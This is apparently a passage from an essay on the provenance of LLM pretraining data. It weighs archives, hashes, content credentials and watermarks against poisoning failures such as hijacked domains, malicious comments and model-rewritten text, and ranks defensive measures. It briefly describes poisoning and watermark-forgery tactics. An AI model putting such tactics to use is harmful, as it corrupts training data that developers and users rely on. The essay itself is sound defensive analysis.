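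Credentials also cannot help authenticate the more than 300 billion pages Common Crawl already holds. A newspaper could sign its 2015 articles today, but the signature would cover the pages as they are now. An old capture with a different menu or advertisement would not match, even if the article's text were identical.

Even with complete coverage, malicious sites such as crawler traps could sign their pages. A developer could block a trap's signer, but only after someone had found the trap.

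Privacy is the other main objection. Signed details of who wrote something, when and with which device can endanger a journalist's source or an anonymous critic of a government. The specification encourages software makers to let people choose which details to include, and allows some details to be removed later. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines the identity systems connected to the standard and treats credentials as a new source of data that companies can store and use. This conflict cannot be fully resolved, because the details people most want to leave out, such as the writer's name, are often the ones a developer needs to establish a text's identity.

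In pretraining, credentials look most promising for archives bought directly from publishers. A developer can ask a few dozen newspapers for signed HTML and keep a list of their certificates, which it could not do for the 41.2 million hosts in a monthly crawl.

### Watermarks on machine-written text

Developers also want to recognise pages that a language model wrote, few of which are likely to have a credential. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the model's provider builds into the text itself. In a common method, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the model's vocabulary are favoured at each step, and the model generates those tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Someone with the key can then count the favoured tokens. If half the vocabulary is favoured, they will make up about 50% of ordinary text and noticeably more of watermarked text.

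The table shows how a detector would perform if watermarked text averaged 65% favoured tokens and each token were independent of the others.

| Length of text | Favoured tokens needed to flag it | Ordinary texts flagged | Watermarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 122 | About 0.1% | About 90% |
| 20 tokens | 17 | About 0.1% | About 4% |

The detector is therefore nearly useless for a short comment but fairly good for an article. However, a web crawl contains so many pages without a watermark that even a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a serious problem. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, illustrate this with one million documents, of which 0.1% have a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest finds 900 watermarked documents and raises 999 false alarms, so only 47.4% of the documents it flags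 have a watermark.

The result depends heavily on how common watermarked text is:

| Documents with a watermark | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged documents that have a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 900 | 99.0% |

At the lowest rate, the 2.2 billion pages of the November 2026 crawl would produce about 2.2 million false alarms. Checking for several companies' watermarks would add more. If a developer tested each document for ten watermarks, each with its own 0.1% false-alarm rate, a million documents would produce about 9,900 false alarms. If 0.1% of the documents had any of the ten watermarks, only about 8% of the flags would be correct.

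Watermarks may be better suited to estimating how much machine-written text a collection contains. In the example with one million documents, a developer would expect about 1,000 flags if no document had a watermark, so 1,899 flags would suggest that roughly 900 are correct, though the developer couldn't tell which. This works only if the developer knows the error rate precisely, because a rate of 0.19% would produce about as many flags in a collection with no watermarked text.

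Phan and colleagues note that paraphrasing and translation can greatly weaken a watermark. A dataset maker who has a language model rewrite web pages may therefore erase their watermarks. Many methods also require the provider's secret key, so the dataset maker must either send documents to the provider for testing or persuade it to share the key. Some methods let anyone check for a watermark, but they have to resist people who would use that access to forge or remove it. No detector can find a watermark in text from a model whose provider never added one.

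Forged watermarks create a further risk for developers who automatically delete flagged pages. Someone who has learned to imitate a provider's watermark can make other text appear to come from its model. An attacker might also be able to get a page deleted without forging a watermark, for example by pasting long passages of genuinely watermarked text into the comments under an article that corrects the wrong dose. Testing comments separately from articles would reduce this risk.

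## The three approaches compared on the same failures

Suppose a developer combines the 2.2 billion pages of Common Crawl's November 2026 release with the broker's bundle of 400 newspaper archives from the earlier example. The broker delivers most of the articles as files and the rest as a list of links for the developer to download. Then six things go wrong:

- A newspaper on the list lets its domain lapse, and a stranger buys it and replaces an article.
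- Someone who stores the crawl edits some of its pages.
- The crawl's index omits pages that are still in the files.
- A reader posts a false claim about a medicine under a genuine article.
- The broker attributes articles to a newspaper that never supplied them.
- Before delivery, the broker has a language model tidy up some articles, and the model changes a dose.

Archives also compute hashes, so the line between archival and cryptographic methods is partly a convention. In the table, cryptographic provenance covers anything that depends on a hash or a secret key, except the credentials that publishers attach. Archival methods are keeping custody, comparing copies, describing collections, and asking earlier holders what they supplied. "Prevents" means the bad text stays out of the corpus, and "detects" means a routine check shows something is wrong. "Helps trace" means the developer can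 use records to find the affected text after learning of the problem some other way.

| Failure | Archival methods | Cryptographic provenance | Content credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page swapped after listing | Prevents, if the broker kept the page itself | Prevents, if the list includes hashes | Detects, if the newspaper signed the original |
| Custodian alters stored pages | Detects, if another copy exists | Detects, if an outsider holds an earlier hash | Detects, if the developer knows the page had a signature |
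| Index hides holdings | Detects, through an inventory | Detects, if the holder publishes a hash for each record | Misses |
| Malicious comment on a genuine page | Helps trace, if someone noted that strangers could post there | Misses | Misses |
| Broker misstates a source | Detects, by asking the named newspapers | Helps trace | Detects, if the newspaper signs its articles |
| Model rewrites the text | Detects, by comparing samples with the originals | Helps trace, if each step has a signed record | Misses, if only the text arrives |

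The archival approach is the only one with no "misses" in its column, but for most of the failures it relies on a person to ask, compare or write something down.

### Verdicts open to dispute

An archive avoids the swapped page because it keeps the article instead of a link to it. But this requires storing the article and accepting the legal risk of copying it, which is partly why people publish lists of links. It also gives the broker a chance to alter the article. Including hashes in the list avoids both swapped pages and altered articles but discards a lot of good material, as Carlini and colleagues found with images. News pages change their menus and advertisements constantly, so a broker would do better to hash only the article's text and state which extractor produced it.

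A custodian who edits a signed page breaks its signature, but if the custodian also deletes the credential, the page looks like any other unsigned page. The developer will notice only if they know that this newspaper signs everything, perhaps because neighbouring captures have signatures. A hash of the whole file would detect the deletion, since removing the credential changes the file.

Hashes of whole files don't reveal hidden index entries, because they all still match, as they did in Common Crawl's dispute with publishers. A published hash for each record lets a developer count the records and compare the total with the index. If a file has 22,000 records and the index lists 21,700, then 300 are hidden. A developer who has downloaded the file can count the records directly, so published hashes mainly help those who work from the index alone. Under the archival approach, the holder lists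 closed material as closed, so that users know it exists. Common Crawl's opt-out registry does this only partly, because it names sites but not the captures Common Crawl holds from them.

The malicious comment is the hardest of the six failures, and a credential that covers the whole page may make it more convincing. In principle, the newspaper could sign the article's text separately, and the developer could keep only the signed passage. That would change "misses" to "prevents", but only for newspapers that adopted the practice, and only if the signed text reached the developer unchanged. A developer could also exclude every page with comments. Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled, which would be about 75 million pages of the November release. Excluding those pages would remove much good writing, and it would miss forums and wikis, where strangers write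 the main text.

A broker who signs a false statement can't later deny making it, which could matter in court, but the signature doesn't reveal that the statement is false. Credentials from the newspapers would be better evidence, but a dishonest broker could remove them and claim that the newspapers never signed. The developer would then have to ask the newspapers, which is the archival method.

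A failed hash check doesn't reveal the changed dose, because even a faithful extract would fail it. Someone has to compare what the extract says with what the newspaper's original says. If the model changed a fact in 1% of the articles, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one changed article. A second language model could do most of the comparing if people checked the differences it reported and the broker still had the originals.

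### Earlier attempts to compare and combine

*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) compared seven tools and sources, including content authenticity techniques, robots.txt, documentation standards and Common Crawl. The criteria were whether users could verify claims about the data, search it, add new kinds of information and attribute it to its sources. Content authenticity techniques did well only on verification and attribution, and Common Crawl only on verification and search.

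They concluded that credentials suit single items, such as one photograph, better than compilations, and that "no complete system for data provenance exists". They wanted existing tools to work together in one framework that covers every medium, lets users check its claims, and preserves attribution as people repackage datasets. They recognised that developers might resist because disclosing a dataset can invite a lawsuit. They therefore suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose, and that those with good reasons for secrecy release at least aggregate statistics.

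The paper said that Common Crawl honoured removal requests and gave The New York Times as the example, but Reisner's investigation the following year found the newspaper's articles still in the files. Even specialists in provenance had accepted Common Crawl's own account, and their comparison did not test whether a custodian's account was accurate. The paper also described C2PA's embedded information as difficult to remove, although anyone can strip it out.

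The point about compilations has held up better. C2PA has since added rules for web pages, but a developer still can't check a page's credential against text extracted from it. Credentials, Croissant files and signed web archives still use separate formats. Research is also split by topic. Hohensinner and colleagues reviewed 95 publications on provenance, transparency and traceability, but left data security for a separate survey.

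Archivists and AI researchers have begun to borrow from each other. *Call to Action CAP for LAMs* (2026) urges libraries, archives and museums to extend their provenance records to work that AI has affected. The University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026) introduces a paper by Frances Corry, who asks whether the documentation practices developed for AI datasets could help archives explain their collections.

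Security agencies have produced the most detailed combination. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends these measures, among others:

- Keep a signed ledger of changes to the data that staff can add to but not rewrite.
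- Sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later change sign the new version.
- Sign each dataset on arrival, and verify the database again when a training run opens it. If the check fails, stop the run and audit the data.
- Use content credentials to track origin, while recognising that they don't show whether content is true.
- Consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromised material.

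The ledger would help with altered pages, and also with rewritten text because every lasting change gets a new entry. It also makes required deletions difficult, as the agencies recognise. One solution is to delete the text but keep its hash and the reason for removal. Because the certificate covers only "known" problems, an honest supplier could sign one for a corpus full of undiscovered poison.

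For web crawls, where neither hashes nor curators offer much protection, the agencies suggest relying on consensus, such as trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This could backfire for text, because someone who posts the same comment on 3,000 sites creates an apparent consensus, while a local newspaper's report of a council meeting may appear only once. The developer would also have to count the sites before removing duplicates. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet crawled data properly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

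CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) directs the guidance mainly at defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Many of these could follow it by using smaller datasets, but a company training a general-purpose language model could hardly do so. For such companies, the guidance describes filtering as a best-effort task for which it is impractical to prescribe exact methods. The agencies also advised using quantum-resistant signatures, which have become more urgent since the NSA's announcement of December 2026.

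### Describing groups of pages instead of single pages

No archivist could examine 2.2 billion pages, but that does not necessarily rule out archival methods. Archivists have faced a smaller version of the problem with paper. In 2004, two-thirds of US repositories had backlogs equal to a third of their collections. The following year, Mark Greene and Dennis Meissner argued in *More Product, Less Process* that archivists should normally describe whole groups of records and save detailed work for collections that justify it.

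Greene (2010) extended the argument in *MPLP* to choosing and describing electronic records. Someone looking for a photograph of Henry Ford with Walt Disney can find it in a few minutes in a folder labelled "Ford with VIPs", without a catalogue entry for every picture. For computer files, Greene suggested combining a description of the group with a search of the individual files. *MPLP 10 Years Later* traces how the approach spread from processing paper to other archival work, including digital collections.

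Even this faster method is far too slow for people to apply to a crawl. Greene and Meissner set a target of 400 cubic feet of records per archivist per year, or about a million sheets at roughly 2,500 sheets per cubic foot. If one web page counts as one sheet, the November release would take one archivist 2,200 years, and another release arrives the next month. Software therefore has to produce most of the description, and the choice of group determines what that description can record.

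| Unit | Number in the November 2026 release | What one description can cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 2.2 billion | The page's address, date, hash and processing | Little, but only software can produce it |
| Host | 41.2 million | The publisher, the kind of site, and whether strangers can post | Who wrote each passage |
| Segment (a batch of crawled pages) | About 100 | Crawl dates, software version and known faults | Who published the pages |

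Segments are easy to describe and useful for recording crawler faults, such as a missing truncation mark. But each one mixes pages from a huge number of sites, so describing it gives no information about who wrote them. Grouping pages by host is closer to the archival principle of grouping records by creator. A one-kilobyte description of each host would total about 41 gigabytes. At ten minutes per host, one person would need about 3,800 working years to describe them all, but less than one year to describe the largest 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues checked licences in much the same way.

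A host is still an imperfect substitute for a creator. A blogging platform may have millions of writers, and a hospital's lapsed domain has had two owners, the hospital and the buyer. A description of the hospital's site would have to be split at the date of sale, or readers could mistake the buyer's medical advice for the hospital's.

Group description also works best for people who know what they are looking for. Greene reports that the angriest objection to the method concerned private papers, because an archivist who describes only the group can overlook a confidential letter inside it. Poison is even harder to spot, because the attacker has tried to make it look like the text around it. If comments with a false claim appeared on 5% of a site's pages, someone who read ten random pages would have only about a 40% chance of seeing one.

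The loss is greatest when the developer has to remove something. Suppose there is one poisoned comment on each of 250 newspaper sites, and each site has 20,000 pages. A developer who recorded only the host would have to discard all five million pages or search them for the message, while one who also kept every page's address could delete only the 250 affected pages. Greene's combination, in which people describe the groups that matter most and software keeps a short record of every page, therefore suits a crawl well.

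Van Ness (2010), in *Much Ado about Paper Clips*, doubts that the evidence for the method was as strong as its supporters believed. Of the 99 repositories in Greene and Meissner's survey, 64 belonged to colleges and universities, so the results were of little use for judging government or business archives. In another survey, 36 repositories used such practices, but 26 of them had started before the 2005 article. Van Ness also argues that slow processing only partly explains backlogs. Greene partly agrees, blaming archivists who accept whatever a donor offers and postpone deciding what to keep.

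This criticism also applies to web corpora. A developer could choose which kinds of site to use before downloading anything, instead of taking everything and relying on filters. O'Neill (2012), in *Born Digital Minimum Processing and Access*, adds that a file with minimal description may be available but not accessible. Anyone can download a Common Crawl release, but it is much harder to find out which of its pages strangers can add text to.

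### Where the trust goes

Another objection to archives is that they depend on an honest custodian. The operator of archive.today edited stored pages, and custody rules could not have prevented this because the operator controlled both the rules and the pages. Supporters of cryptography can argue that a hash deposited elsewhere would have exposed the edits even if nobody had suspected them.

Neither a hash nor a signature would expose a page that the crawler's operator had invented. Cryptography helps mainly by shortening the time during which the developer has to trust the custodian. Without an outside check, that time lasts as long as the archive holds the page, perhaps for decades, whereas an outside hash limits it mainly to the period before the hash leaves the archive's control. A separate capture by an unrelated crawler reduces the remaining risk, since both operators would have to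 invent the same page.

Secret keys also need custody, which means someone has to decide who may use a key, replace it when an employee leaves, and preserve evidence that it was valid when it was used to sign. InterPARES asks record-keepers for the same kinds of controls, so a signing system with careless staff can be less trustworthy than a well-run archive without signatures. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's own ledger unless one of them holds an earlier hash of it.

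Content credentials rely on trust in publishers and in the companies that certify their software. They suit a newspaper with a known editor and a reputation to protect. They are less useful for an unfamiliar site, where valid signatures show only that the same unknown person probably signed all the pages.

### Who gets left out

Provenance rules can favour large organisations. A publisher with technical staff can sign its pages, keep its edit history and answer a developer's questions, but the publisher of a village newsletter or a minority-language blog probably can't. Rules that are expensive to follow also hurt small developers. Longpre and colleagues warned that an onerous standard could burden poorly funded researchers and further benefit large AI companies. Small developers' access to data is already shrinking. HOLO's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) quotes Longpre as saying that websites'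 growing restrictions would affect academics and non-commercial groups as well as AI companies.

The agencies' advice to use authoritative sources wherever possible could have the same effect. The advice is reasonable for a system that recommends medicine doses, but applying it to a whole pretraining corpus would remove much of the informal writing from which models learn how people ordinarily talk.

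Excluding small publishers can also make poisoning easier in one respect. If a corpus came in equal parts from 400 publishers, each would supply 0.25% of it. An intruder who took over one publisher's system could control more than the 0.1% used in several of the poisoning experiments. Fewer publishers would be easier to vet, but each vetting mistake would affect a larger share of the corpus.

People usually answer the exclusion objection by proposing free tools, which have worked before. Most websites now use TLS, partly because the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues free certificates and has automated their renewal. Free tools might spread page signing in the same way, but they would not help with pages that nobody maintains any more.

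For now, it is better to treat provenance as information about a page than as a requirement for including it. A developer can keep unsigned pages but give them less weight on subjects where a false statement could do serious harm. Before adopting any rule, the developer should also count how many pages it would remove from each language, country and kind of site. A monthly count of pages by domain ending would have revealed Common Crawl's faulty exclusion list much sooner.

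### An order of measures

The table ranks measures for the imagined corpus by cost, coverage, and whether the developer could still take them later. The storage and computing figures are for the November release.

| Measure | Approximate cost | Failures it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the files as delivered, hash every file and page, and give the combined hash to an outsider | Storage for the files, a little over an hour on 100 processor cores, and 70 GB for the hashes | Alterations after delivery |
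| 2. Keep each document's address, capture time and supplier through every step | 220 GB, at 100 bytes per page | Tracing any of the six |
| 3. Log all rewriting, and require the broker to do so | Up to another 220 GB | Rewritten text |
| 4. Compare file hashes with another organisation that downloaded the same release | Tens of megabytes and a willing partner | Alterations before delivery |
| 5. Count the records in the files against the index | Little, since the developer reads the files anyway | Hidden holdings |
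| 6. Require hashes for linked articles, original exports and named sources, and contact 60 of the 400 newspapers | A harder negotiation and perhaps two weeks of staff time | Swapped pages, misstated sources and undisclosed rewriting |
| 7. Separate comments from articles, and describe the largest 10,000 hosts by hand | New extraction software and about a year of one person's time | Malicious comments |
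| 8. Check publishers' credentials | Little for a few dozen newspapers, but up to one extra request per page for a crawl | Swapped or altered pages and misstated sources |

Saving, hashing and logging come first because the developer can't do them retroactively. A hash computed next year can reveal only changes made after that, and nobody can reconstruct a prompt that the broker didn't keep. The training software should also check the hashes when a run begins, as NSA, CISA, FBI and their partners recommend. Otherwise, an intruder could change the files unnoticed between delivery and training.

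A small laboratory that uses only free data could do most of the first five with one or two engineers. A developer that buys data should settle the sixth before signing the contract, because it loses most of its bargaining power once it has paid. Checking credentials should move up the list if the corpus comes mainly from newspapers that already sign their pages. It can wait for an ordinary crawl, since few pages are likely to have credentials.

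Separating comments comes late only because it takes a lot of work. It is the only measure in the table aimed at a failure that both cryptographic provenance and content credentials miss, and an attacker can cause that failure without access to the developer's or the broker's systems. A developer that doesn't have the resources to describe 10,000 hosts could start by using software to mark pages that have a recognisable comment system during text extraction.

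Proofs of TLS sessions and of training data can wait until a regulator or customer asks for them, because they help a developer convince outsiders but wouldn't remove any poisoned pages from this corpus.

Some of the budget should go to testing the finished model, because provenance records would not reveal weaknesses that a model develops by learning shortcuts from genuine data. Reese and colleagues found that these weaknesses can resemble backdoors even without an attacker, as when a model learns to predict grass wherever there are cows. They recommend combining careful data sourcing with filters on the running system and continuous monitoring.
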